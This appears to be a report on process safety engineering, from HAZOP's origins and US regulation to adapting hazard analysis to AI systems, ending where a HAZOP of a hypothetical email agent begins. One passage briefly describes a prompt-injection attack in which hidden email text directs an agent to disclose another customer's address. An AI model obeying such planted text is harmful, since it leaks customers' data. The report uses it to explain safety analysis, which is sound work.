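# Process safety engineering and AI systems: hazard analysis, misuse, operator error and operation under load

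## Background: process safety, aviation safety and AI systems

Process safety is the branch of engineering that works to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle dangerous materials, such as oil refineries, chemical works and gas terminals. It developed within chemical engineering in the second half of the twentieth century. Aviation has a similar discipline for aircraft and their equipment. Both deal mainly with unintended harm, which can start when a valve sticks, a technician misreads a gauge or a plant runs harder than its designers planned. Companies now connect AI models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, where similar problems can arise, and some safety engineers have begun to ask how much of the older practice applies to these systems.

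### Process safety and workplace safety

No single definition of process safety is generally accepted. The best-known one, from an American industry body called the Center for Chemical Process Safety, focuses on incidents that could release hazardous materials or energy. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2025) refers instead to a potential "loss of control of a hazardous material or energy", because attention to control can be the key to preventing an incident. This wording is also easier to apply outside the process industries, since a company can lose control of what happens to a database even though the database contains nothing that could leak and burn.

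Process safety deals with larger amounts of energy and with rarer, far worse accidents than ordinary workplace safety, which covers slips, falls, cuts and strained backs. It also focuses more on the plant itself than on the people who work around it. The Australian chapter gives the example of a road tanker for liquefied gas. The driver's posture and the weight of the hoses are workplace safety matters, while process safety covers the strength of the tank, the pressure relief and the devices that seal a hose when it breaks away.

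Managers who confuse personal safety with process safety can misjudge how safe their operations are. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian researcher on industrial disasters quoted in the chapter, notes that no airline would advertise its staff injury rate as proof that its aircraft are safe, since those injuries come largely from baggage handling. A refinery can likewise eliminate sprained ankles without reducing its risk of an explosion. The same caution applies to any system in which minor mistakes are common and the worst ones are rare.

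### How accidents produced the rules

Until the 1960s, chemical plants were mostly small and easy to start and stop. Then pressures and temperatures rose, plants grew about tenfold, and many came to depend on a single production line that exchanged by-products with neighbouring plants. With more stored energy and more connections, one fault could do much more damage.

Regulation followed the disasters. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, after a badly assessed temporary modification, pushed companies to review changes and study their designs systematically. A dioxin release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive requiring plant owners to demonstrate how they kept their operations safe, which is the idea behind the safety case. Governments extended that duty to offshore oil and gas after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The Australian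 Institute of Health and Safety lists 28 disasters since 1974, which it calls a small subset. They killed more than 5,500 people, over half of them in the 1984 toxic release at Bhopal in India.

In the United States, the turning point was an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, in October 1989. It killed 23 people and injured 132, according to *Process Safety Management* (2000), a booklet from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* traced the agency's July 1990 proposal to that accident. It noted that many plants already followed much of what the proposal contained; the change was that federal law would require it. Congress ordered such a rule in November 1990. The final rule (OSHA, 1992) was meant to prevent chemical accidents or minimise their consequences. The Environmental Protection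 Agency later issued a companion rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996).

The 1992 rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, is in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of any of some 130 substances, for example 1,500 pounds of chlorine, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exemptions. Its core is the process hazard analysis, a structured review of what could go wrong and what would prevent it. Before starting one, the employer must write down what the plant contains and how it works, including the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow and the consequences of going outside them. A team then carries out the analysis using a recognised method such as HAZOP, which looks for ways a design could depart from its intended operation. At least one member must have experience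 with the process being analysed. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

Most of the remaining duties keep the plant and its paperwork in step:

- The employer certifies the operating procedures as current every year and retrains operators at least every three years.
- Inspectors test pressure vessels, relief valves, alarms and shutdown systems, and the employer corrects what they find.
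- Under management of change, someone reviews any modification for its effect on safety before it happens, unless the new part meets the same specification as the old one.
- New plants, and those with significant modifications, go through a safety review before dangerous material enters them.
- An investigation begins within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so.
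- Every three years the employer certifies an audit of its own compliance.

Other provisions cover contractors, welding permits, emergency plans and employee consultation. Employers cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold information from the people who carry out the analysis.

These duties require a company to follow a procedure, which it can do badly. In 2005, thirteen years after the rule, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Hopkins's study describes cost pressure on maintenance, warning events that managers ignored, and risk assessments based on wrong assumptions. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote widely on such accidents, thought that industry mostly knew how to prevent them, but that individuals learn and then leave, and "the organisation as a whole forgets".

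### Aviation and the whole aircraft

Aviation engineers start a safety analysis with the functions of the whole aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* lists typical functions, including controlling thrust, controlling the flight path and controlling the aircraft on the ground. Analysts divide each into smaller functions, such as slowing down after landing, and ask what happens if one fails. An industry guideline, SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), covers the assessment of aircraft, systems and equipment.

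The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), judges equipment in the same way. Its main safety requirement for the systems of large aircraft applies, in the words of the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), to any system "as installed on the airplane". Software has no approval of its own. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, explain the reason in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024): a program can do harm only through its surroundings, so the question of its safety has no answer until someone says where it will run and what it will control. The FAA therefore certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software for its part in a specific function of a specific aircraft. (Under the FAA's *Order 8110.49A*, software approval can also accompany the authorisation of a piece of equipment.)

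Bloomfield and Rushby describe a usual order of work in which engineers first describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. They then specify in detail how the system will work, build it, and verify that the result meets the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft has crashed because its builders failed at verification, and that all the failures trace back to incomplete or mistaken safety requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic trim function could push the nose down on a false reading from one sensor. The designers had not dealt with the hazard of that single fault. Bloomfield and Rushby assert the claim from long experience and do not tabulate the accidents. If it holds, even thorough testing of a product against its specification misses the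 most likely source of disaster.

Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, assigns no likelihood to software failures, because the same inputs produce the same failure every time. Its assessors consider the worst credible failure instead. This reasoning applies poorly to language models, because their output usually varies from run to run. A failure frequency is therefore meaningful for a language model, though it may be hard to measure.

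### From hazard to harm

Words like "hazard" and "risk" mean different things in different fields, so it helps to define them with one simple example, a large pressure vessel that stores liquid propane at a chemical plant.

The vessel's *design intent*, meaning what it should do within stated limits, is to hold propane up to 85 per cent full, which leaves room for the liquid to expand. The *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm, is the stock of flammable liquid under pressure, which is present even when nothing goes wrong. During a delivery, the level gauge sticks at 70 per cent. This is the *initiating event*, which starts the sequence. The pump keeps running and the level passes 85 per cent, which is a *deviation* from the design intent.

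What happens next depends on the *safeguards*, the measures that prevent a hazard from causing harm or limit the harm. The high-level alarm stays silent because it relies on the stuck gauge. A separate float switch should close the inlet valve. If it does, the filling stops and the vessel is in a *safe state*, where the hazard is no longer active. The plant has had a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and under the US rule the company may still have to investigate it. If the switch fails too, the vessel fills, the pressure climbs and propane escapes through the relief valve. Gas detectors and a ban on open flames nearby can still limit the damage. *Harm*, meaning injury, death or destruction, occurs only if the propane cloud ignites with people or equipment within reach. *Risk* combines how likely that outcome is with how bad it would be.

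### An AI agent with a mailbox and a database

The AI systems in this report are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software tools, so that some of its output runs as commands, for example to send a message or change a record. *Guardrails* are safeguards around the model, such as a filter on its input or output. Usually one company develops the model and another deploys it for its own purposes.

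Under that division of labour, a developer who sells a general-purpose model does not know whether customers will use it to draft poems or close bank accounts, so the company that builds the application must carry out the early steps of the aviation process, from describing the environment to checking the safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the later steps are also hard, because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works, and they favour simple, well-tested checks outside the model. They wrote in 2024 and describe themselves as outsiders to AI. Models have changed a great deal since then, but developers still cannot list the hazards of deployments they have not seen.

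Suppose a furniture retailer deploys an agent to handle customer email. About 1,000 messages arrive on a normal day. The agent reads each one, looks up the sender in the customer database, edits the record if necessary and sends a reply. Its design intent is to change only the record of the customer who wrote, and only as that customer asked. The retailer has installed three safeguards: a filter that screens incoming mail, a program that holds any command affecting more than 20 records until a support supervisor approves it, and a nightly backup. The supervisor also writes the agent's instructions. In this example, the supervisor is the *operator*, the person who runs or supervises the system, and the customers are its users. The hazard is the agent's standing permission to alter records, and the possible harms range from a sofa delivered to the wrong house to the loss of every customer's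 order history.

Things can go wrong here in four ways without anyone meaning harm.

An *internal error* is harmful behaviour that arises inside the system, with no attacker and no mistake by its users. For example, suppose a retailer has two customers called Maria Lopez. One asks to close her account, and the agent closes the other customer's account instead. No component has broken, and the 20-record check allows the command because it affects only one record.

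In *operator error*, the supervisor makes the mistake. She wants to archive accounts with no orders in the past five years, but types "archive accounts with no orders" and approves the resulting command without opening the list of accounts. The command archives the account of everyone who signed up this week and hasn't bought anything yet.

*Foreseeable misuse* is use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, the sales staff notice how quickly the mailbox responds and start forwarding spreadsheets of trade-fair contacts for the agent to enter. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that guidance on human factors mostly assumes a trained operator, whereas AI products also reach the general public, who put them to "off-label or imaginative" uses.

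*Load* causes trouble when demand exceeds what the system can handle, and the system can then fail even if each part is working within its own specification. For example, a carrier goes on strike and 15,000 emails arrive in a day. The database slows down, commands time out, the agent reissues them, and some customers get two replacement tables. The supervisor, who normally approves a handful of held commands, now faces hundreds and stops reading them.

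### Accident and attack

An *attack* is a deliberate attempt to make a system cause harm or to defeat its safeguards. For example, someone might send the retailer an email with hidden text that instructs the agent to reply with another customer's address, a technique known as prompt injection. Engineers of critical systems have traditionally treated such cases separately. In the classical usage that Bloomfield and Rushby follow, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm the surroundings may do to the system. Aviation vocabulary includes a similar distinction. In a glossary from the training firm Sassofia (2023), an "event" includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage.

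People who work on AI tend to use "safety" for both accidental and malicious harm, and Bloomfield and Rushby think accidental harm has received too little attention. They criticise the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges AI companies made in 2024, for concentrating on malicious users of very capable future systems, when merely imperfect AI can do serious damage without malice.

Safety and security overlap, since an attack on a system can harm the people around it. The agent may edit the wrong Maria Lopez's record because hidden text misdirected it or because it confused two customers with the same name, and the nightly backup can repair the edit in either case. The retailer can use past mail to estimate how often the confusion will recur, since the rate depends on how many customers share a name. Attacks are harder to predict because an attacker who finds one route closed will look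 for another.

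## HAZOP: finding hazards as departures from design intent

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a series of meetings in which a team works through a design piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from what its designers intended. The team combines a short list of prompts called guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow and temperature. The method dates from the 1960s and is probably still the most widely used way of finding hazards in the process industries.

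### Origin at ICI

In the early 1960s, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, already had several ways of reviewing its designs. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, the company concluded that the quality of these reviews depended too heavily on who took part, and it wanted a more formal method. In 1963 or 1964 (accounts differ), three people began to study the design of a new phenol plant, meeting three days a week for four months. They started with critical examination, which questions each part of a design and looks for alternatives, and so tends to produce a different design. They later switched to looking for deviations, which tests the existing design.

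ICI also had commercial reasons to persist, because its new, larger plants were hard to get running. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of startup. ICI ran the first full trial of the finished method on a boiler plant in 1968.

People outside ICI learned of HAZOP in 1974, when ICI staff taught a course on it for the Institution of Chemical Engineers. C&I's *Safety first* (2016) recounts that the course took place shortly after the Flixborough explosion and filled up. An industry guide followed in 1977, and Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser at the time of the course, published the first book on the subject in 1983. The current international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), extends the method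 beyond chemical plants, with worked examples on automatic train protection and emergency planning.

### The procedure

The project first freezes the design so that everyone studies the same version. The main document is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments and how they connect. Feltoe (2013), who has led these studies, warns in *HAZOP failure* that uncontrolled later changes to the design make the results for those areas meaningless. Feltoe also wants a separate design review beforehand to check that the plant will work. The HAZOP team then assumes that it will and looks for ways it could fail.

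The leader divides the drawing into nodes, which are sections small enough to have a clear design intent, such as one supply line or one vessel. If the nodes are too large, the team loses track of what happens inside them, and if they are too small, the team repeats itself for weeks. For each node, the team writes down the design intent with figures, because "more flow" means little unless the normal flow is stated.

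Then the team takes a parameter, such as flow, pressure, temperature or level, and pairs it with each guide word in turn. The leader leaves out pairs that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature". For every credible deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards already in the design. If the safeguards look too weak, the team adds an action and names the person responsible for it. The team does not stop to design a solution unless it is obvious, because a group can easily spend a morning on a single valve.

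Seven guide words are standard. The examples here come from a line that supplies cooling water to a reactor.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the design intent happens | The pump stops and no water arrives |
| More | A quantity is higher than intended | The water flows too fast |
| Less | A quantity is lower than intended | The water flows too slowly |
| As well as | Something happens in addition to the intent | Solvent gets into the water |
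| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Trapped air keeps water out of the top of the jacket |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intent happens | Water runs back towards the pump |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | Someone connects a steam hose to the water inlet |

### Cooling water for a reactor

Suppose a stirred reactor holds five tonnes of liquid at 80 °C, and the reaction gives off about 230 kilowatts of heat. Above 110 °C the mixture starts to decompose and could burst the vessel. A pump draws cooling water from the basin of a cooling tower and sends it through a jacket around the reactor. A control valve opens wider when the reactor warms up. A water tank on the roof serves as a backup. Its pipe joins the supply line just before the jacket, and its valve opens automatically if the water pressure drops.

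The node is the line from the basin to the jacket. Its design intent is to deliver 20 cubic metres of clean water an hour at 20 °C. At that rate the water leaves the jacket about 10 °C warmer and carries off all the heat of the reaction. Part of the team's worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | A power cut stops the pump | The reactor overheats within minutes | Alarm at 90 °C; roof tank | Add a low-flow alarm to the water line |
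| Less flow | Dirt slowly clogs the strainer | The control valve opens wider to compensate, until it has no reserve left | Alarm at 90 °C | Add an alarm for a valve that stays almost fully open |
| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The reaction stalls with its ingredients unspent | Low-temperature alarm | Write a procedure for stalled batches |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops and the roof tank opens | Tank water runs back through the pump and misses the jacket | None | Fit a non-return valve after the pump |
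| Solvent as well as water | Corrosion cracks the reactor wall | Flammable solvent reaches the cooling tower | None | Inspect the wall; fit a vapour detector at the tower |

It takes about 10 megajoules to warm five tonnes of this liquid by 1 °C, so with "no flow" of cooling water the temperature starts to rise by 1.4 °C a minute. At that rate the reactor would take more than 20 minutes to reach 110 °C, but many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C. If this one does, the first ten degrees take about five minutes, the next ten take two and a half, and the last ten take a little more than one, which makes about nine minutes in all. The alarm at 90 °C would leave the operators less than four minutes, while a low-flow alarm would sound as soon as the water stopped and give them all nine.

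"Less flow" reveals a fault that nobody would see in the control room. As the strainer clogs, the controller keeps opening the valve, so the flow and the reactor temperature stay normal for weeks. Then a hot day or a slightly more reactive batch requires more cooling, and the valve can't open any further. "More flow" can also be dangerous. C&I describes a reaction that fails to start because the vessel is too cold. When an operator tries to correct this, the reaction can release heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

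The least obvious finding comes from "reverse flow". Under "no flow", the team had already listed the roof tank as a safeguard, and an engineer checking the drawing for a backup would have found the tank and looked no further. When the team asks how water could run backwards in this line, someone notices that it could drain through the stopped pump into the basin. The control valve would not stop it, because the controller opens the valve fully as the reactor heats up. Most of the emergency water would therefore drain away without reaching the jacket during the kind of power cut it was meant for. The team then corrects its entry for "no flow".

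### The team, the effort and operability

The leader should be skilled in the method and independent of the design team, while the others supply knowledge of the plant. A recorder keeps the worksheet. A design engineer explains how the plant should respond, and an operator explains what people do in practice. Someone from maintenance and other specialists join as needed. The usual advice is to have at least five people.

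For a medium-sized chemical plant (around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping), the study takes about 40 meetings, or one for every 30 items. If five people attend and each meeting lasts half a day, they spend 100 working days in total, before any preparation or follow-up. Meeting for longer each day saves little time. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, recommend stopping at half a day because productivity drops sharply in the afternoon, and Crawley has seen a team's concentration collapse in under five minutes.

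The "operability" in the name covers faults that make a plant hard to run or spoil its output without endangering anyone. A cooling-water strainer that clogs every month, so that the plant has to stop while someone cleans it, is an operability problem that a second strainer in parallel would solve. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, say that finding such problems makes a HAZOP attractive to a company, because they are frequent and solving them pays off quickly.

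Once a plant has been running for years, the incentive to use HAZOP to solve everyday problems mostly disappears, because the staff have already dealt with them. Some companies conclude that an old plant does not need a HAZOP. Rushton and colleagues reply that even fifteen satisfactory years provide little evidence about rare accidents. After fifteen years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as one every five years, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

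### How many hazards a HAZOP finds

HAZOP teams have found serious problems in equipment that others took for granted. Crawley describes a 1984 study of drilling on the Clyde oil platform, which found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal of a degasser, a vessel that removes gas from returning drilling mud. The engineers made the seal deeper. Crawley notes that gas later blew out the corresponding seal on the Deepwater Horizon rig, where the degasser was an off-the-shelf item, and escaped into the drilling area.

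One success doesn't show what proportion of hazards teams find, and researchers have rarely tried to measure it. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged which of the factors behind each incident an analyst would have identified with HAZOP or three other methods. The proportion identified was 55 per cent overall, with 66 per cent for physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions and 33 per cent for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken readings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

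These figures cover the four methods together, and they depend on the researchers' opinion of what an analysis would have found. Judging the methods by incidents is also harsh, because it leaves out the hazards that designers spotted and removed. Even so, the drop from equipment to management is large, which fits a method whose main document is a drawing of the equipment.

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared finished HAZOP studies of real oil and gas facilities with the results of another method applied to the same drawings. In that method, an analyst follows the flow through the plant before the team meets, imagines each component failing in turn, and lists the causes of trouble for the team to discuss. After duplicates were removed, the HAZOP of a heavy-oil facility had listed 58 causes and the other method 93. At a natural gas well, the figures were 67 and 119. The heavy-oil HAZOP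 listed no general failures, such as the loss of electric power or of the compressed air that drives the instruments.

MacGregor promotes the rival method and prepared its lists, and the comparison counts causes without weighing how dangerous each was. The HAZOP teams also found items that could not have come from the drawings, including five at the heavy-oil facility, all from people who knew the site and its maintenance. But if those five were not on the longer list of 93, at most 53 of the HAZOP's 58 items matched it, so the HAZOP missed at least 40.

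Accident investigations also show that hazard analyses miss hazards. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), by Kaszniak of the US Chemical Safety Board, examined the board's past cases. According to MacGregor's summary, these were 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282, and the most common contributing failure was that the hazard analysis had not identified a credible cause. The cases show that missed hazards can contribute to major incidents, but they cannot give a general rate of missed hazards because investigators only see plants where something went wrong.

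### Leaders, tired teams and box-ticking

Practitioners disagree about whether HAZOPs miss hazards because of the method or the way people use it. MacGregor complains that the industry usually blames an inexperienced leader or a lack of management support, and rarely the method. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, argues that a HAZOP finds nearly all the major accident scenarios if it has a competent leader, expert team members, reasonably current drawings and separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. The firm says that when a study has missed something, the client has usually declined those separate studies. The firm sells HAZOPs, but its own staff also say that most of the industry falls well short. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most analyses cover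 less than 10 per cent of the hazards in those three phases.

Common practice falls well short of the ideal. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that a large majority had altered the industry guidelines, each in its own way. Some recorded only the points that led to an action. Nobody can later tell from such a record whether the team judged a hazard to be under control or never considered it.

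In Feltoe's experience, the two most common problems are too little time and the lack of a proper design review beforehand. A manager may also dominate the discussion, or the design engineer may answer every deviation with reasons why it can't happen. MacGregor suspected fatigue at the heavy-oil facility, where the HAZOP team matched the rival list early on but found only a fifth as many causes in the last section. But at the gas well the team did best in the last section, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

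Crawley writes that by the 1980s many HAZOP leaders simply recited combinations of guide word and parameter, including meaningless ones, and teams grew so used to this that they objected when a leader left any out. Crawley would prefer a leader to ask what happens if a particular pump trips than to repeat "no flow." Some companies also neglected the actions that came out of the meetings. Lack of follow-up is still on a list of ten common failings that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published in 2025.

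The method has some protection against lapses, because the same problem often comes up under more than one guide word. Crawley reasons that if a team overlooks a problem with probability F each time it comes up, the chance of overlooking it twice is F². A team that misses 30 per cent of problems the first time they come up would miss only 9 per cent after the second. But this assumes that the two oversights are independent, and they seldom are when the same people look at the same drawing.

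Crawley describes a refrigeration system whose drain had a non-return valve with a spring stronger than the pressure that was supposed to open it, so no oil could drain out. The symbol on the drawing did not show the type of valve, so the team could have discussed the drain repeatedly without finding the fault. The non-return valve that the team recommended for the cooling-water line could fail in a similar way. For critical equipment, Crawley advises following the HAZOP with a component-by-component failure analysis.

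In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had independent analysts study the same object in parallel and compared their results with other methods and real accidents. Suokas traced many of the omissions in the analyses to the search itself, which relies more on rules of thumb than on an algorithm. A fixed list of guide words ensures that the team asks certain questions, but people must still answer them from memory or imagination. Several groups have tried to automate the search. Pasman and Rogers report that only 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios produced by one such system, from around 2000, were correct and useful, though other developers claimed much better results.

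### What the method cannot find by design

A HAZOP looks for departures from the design intent, so even an alert team with accurate drawings and plenty of time can miss a hazard that is present when everything goes as intended. In the reactor example, the team asks what happens above and below 80 °C. If the mixture also decomposes slowly at 80 °C, and the chemists never tested for that, the plant can explode while running exactly as designed. A chemist in the room might raise the point, but no guide word prompts the team to consider it. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, lists chemical reactivity among the subjects that HAZOP handles badly.

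Dividing a plant into nodes can also lead a team to underestimate events that affect many sections at once, such as a power cut or a flood. The team may judge the effect on each section tolerable without adding the effects up. For example, the emergency tank might be large enough for one reactor but not for four that lose their cooling together. Primatech therefore recommends adding "global nodes", which cover the whole process or a feature that several sections share. HAZOP is also weak at finding hazards that arise from combinations of deviations, since the team normally considers one deviation at a time. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more broadly that the method's assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

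Global nodes do not address a mistaken design intent, which engineers have to catch before the drawings exist. ICI made HAZOP the third of its hazard studies, after one when a plant was being conceived and another when it was being specified.

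## HAZOP applied to AI systems

Engineers began adapting HAZOP to computers in the early 1990s. They usually treat data as the flow, so the team asks what happens if a reading is missing or late, much as it would for cooling water. This works well for simple values such as a temperature. But a camera image contains far more than one number, and no programmer writes down how a neural network should recognise a pedestrian. Researchers who apply HAZOP to learned components have therefore had to decide whether the old guide words still work, and what counts as a deviation when nobody has specified the correct behaviour in detail.

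### Old guide words for machine perception

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) applies HAZOP to the systems a car uses to recognise its surroundings. These systems build an internal picture of the road, and the software that steers and brakes has nothing else to check that picture against. In this analysis, a deviation is a difference between the picture and the real road.

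Molloy and McDermid began with eleven standard guide words, made up of the seven from the cooling-water example and four about time and order ("early", "late", "before" and "after"). Most were easy to apply. "Other than" covers a wrong classification, such as a Tesla mistaking the moon for an amber traffic light. "More" covers extra detections, such as when a system for guiding aircraft on the ground detected joints in the concrete as well as the painted lines. Molloy and McDermid dropped "before" and "after" because the order in which objects entered the picture did not matter for their purposes. They added "intermittent" for an object that the system identifies, loses and identifies again.

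In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, its software kept reclassifying her (an "intermittent" deviation in HAZOP terms), and it identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact (a "late" deviation). Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, and at one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes when she was crossing the road. The changing labels would have mattered less if the software had kept that record. A HAZOP team therefore has to know how the rest of the car uses each output before it can judge how serious a deviation is.

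The worksheets cover lane keeping by camera and distance keeping by radar, on motorways, other main roads and town streets. If the car underestimates the curvature of the next bend, for example, it enters too fast and may cross into oncoming traffic. Applying the guide word "reverse" to the distance to the vehicle in front gives a physically impossible value, since a forward-facing radar cannot detect a car behind it. Molloy and McDermid would still require the system to detect and reject such values. They recall a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible readings.

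The worksheets describe consequences better than causes. They repeatedly list the same few causes, such as a faulty camera or "incorrect interpretation of camera data". From these a designer can learn what to guard against, but hardly anything about why the network would go wrong. Molloy and McDermid accept that competent designers might have caught many of these problems anyway, but reply that such problems still reach cars on the road. They chose their guide words after studying known failures, so the good fit with the Tempe crash is weak evidence that a team would have predicted the crash.

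### Adding levels and guide words

A HAZOP of a finished car does not cover the people who labelled its training images. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried to include such people in their analysis of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock. They studied it at three levels: the whole vehicle, the development of the network, and the layers inside the network.

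Ordinary guide words were enough to analyse the whole vehicle. For example, if no data arrives from the camera, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. The remedies include a second guidance system based on sound and a rule to keep a safe distance when uncertain. For the development work, Qi and colleagues redefined "more" and "less" to refer to amounts of data, and "part of" to mean an incomplete structure or setting. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). One finding was that human labelling errors lower the network's accuracy, so the developers should check the labels.

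The study of the development work is the most useful addition, because it covers mistakes that don't appear in a diagram of the vehicle. The analysis of the network's layers is much less substantial. In one row, the problem is that a network with too few layers extracts features imprecisely, and the recommendation is to add more layers. Engineers can specify what a pump should deliver, but they rarely have a specification for a single layer of a network, so there is little for the layer to deviate from.

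Some of the new guide words also overlap with the old ones. "Wrong" is close to "other than", and "incomplete" is close to "part of". Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause. This is a problem for their method because it traces hazards between levels partly by matching guide words.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), funded a more radical adaptation. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, considers a small driverless vehicle that carries raw materials and finished parts between machines in a factory. It has no wires or tracks to follow. Software steers it using cameras and laser sensors, and must avoid people, pallets and other vehicles. Chambers's published worksheet has five rows, and none of them uses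 a classical guide word:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Glare; a sensor out of calibration | Check sensor data in real time |
| Bias amplification | It detects some objects poorly, such as dark ones | Too little variety in the training data | Add unusual cases to the training data |
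| Overconfidence | It misjudges its clearance and tries a risky manoeuvre | Nobody properly validated its confidence scores | Include uncertainty in route planning |
| Drift | Its movements become erratic over time | The factory changes; equipment ages | Detect drift as it happens |
| Generalisation failure | It responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Too few novel situations in training | Build better simulations |

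Most of these guide words name a cause. The standard HAZOP guide word "No", combined with "detection of an obstacle", could lead a team to the reflective floor or the dark objects, but the team would then have to work out why the vehicle missed them. With "bias amplification", the team starts from the assumption that the training data is at fault. Naming causes helps engineers who know factories but have never worked with a neural network, and Chambers wants a method they can use alongside AI specialists. But because the guide words list known weaknesses, they are less useful for finding a failure that nobody has seen before.

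The existing design also depends on people, since the safeguards in three of the worksheet's five rows include someone who takes over or stops the vehicle. Chambers labels the worksheet "conceptual" and describes the whole approach, which also adapts failure-mode tables and protection-layer worksheets, as an initial step. He also notes that it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. The worksheet shows that an engineer can fill in the rows, but not yet that a team using the new words would find more hazards than a team using the old ones.

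### Capabilities and expectations as baselines

When OpenAI's researchers assessed Codex, an early language model for writing code, they could not start from a narrow purpose because customers could send it any request. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contained the first findings, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described the method. The team worked through broad sources of hazard, such as applications, legal oversight and the model's tendency to depart from what its user wanted. The method was not a HAZOP and used no guide words.

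Before doing so, they measured what Codex could do. It handled two or three related variables but did poorly with four or more, and it failed at programs that run several processes at once. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

The team rated the possibility that Codex would help someone build a weapons system 1E, because the model was not capable enough. When a programmer's code already contained a bug, Codex tended to add more, some of which could make the finished software insecure. The team rated this more ordinary hazard worse, at 2B, which under their scheme means "stop operations and rectify immediately". They expected measures such as automated code checks to reduce it to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior management.

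Measuring capabilities gave the team a starting point when they had no design intent, but the resulting ratings go out of date quickly. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the 1E rating might rise as models improved. Current models write far larger and more difficult programs, so that rating is now only of historical interest. A new pump can also make part of a HAZOP obsolete, but a plant's owner usually knows when one has been installed and what it can deliver.

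Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, measure deviations against what users expect. Their family of methods, X-HAZOP, includes one for ethical hazards, which they tried with five people and an assistive robot called Ari. For the guide word "more", the participants considered what would happen if the robot did more than its user expected, and identified loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence. For "opposite", partly in combination with the robot's autonomy, they identified deception and loss of trust.

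This baseline can reveal hazards that an ordinary HAZOP misses, because a robot can do exactly what its designers intended and still surprise the person it is helping. However, the evidence is limited. The group did not have time to go through all the guide words. Participants believed they would have missed several of the hazards without the method, but no second group tried to find them without it. Participants also considered the discussion after the guide words the most useful part.

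### A HAZOP of the email agent

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among the risk management strategies for systems built on language models. The furniture retailer's email agent can illustrate how such a study might go.

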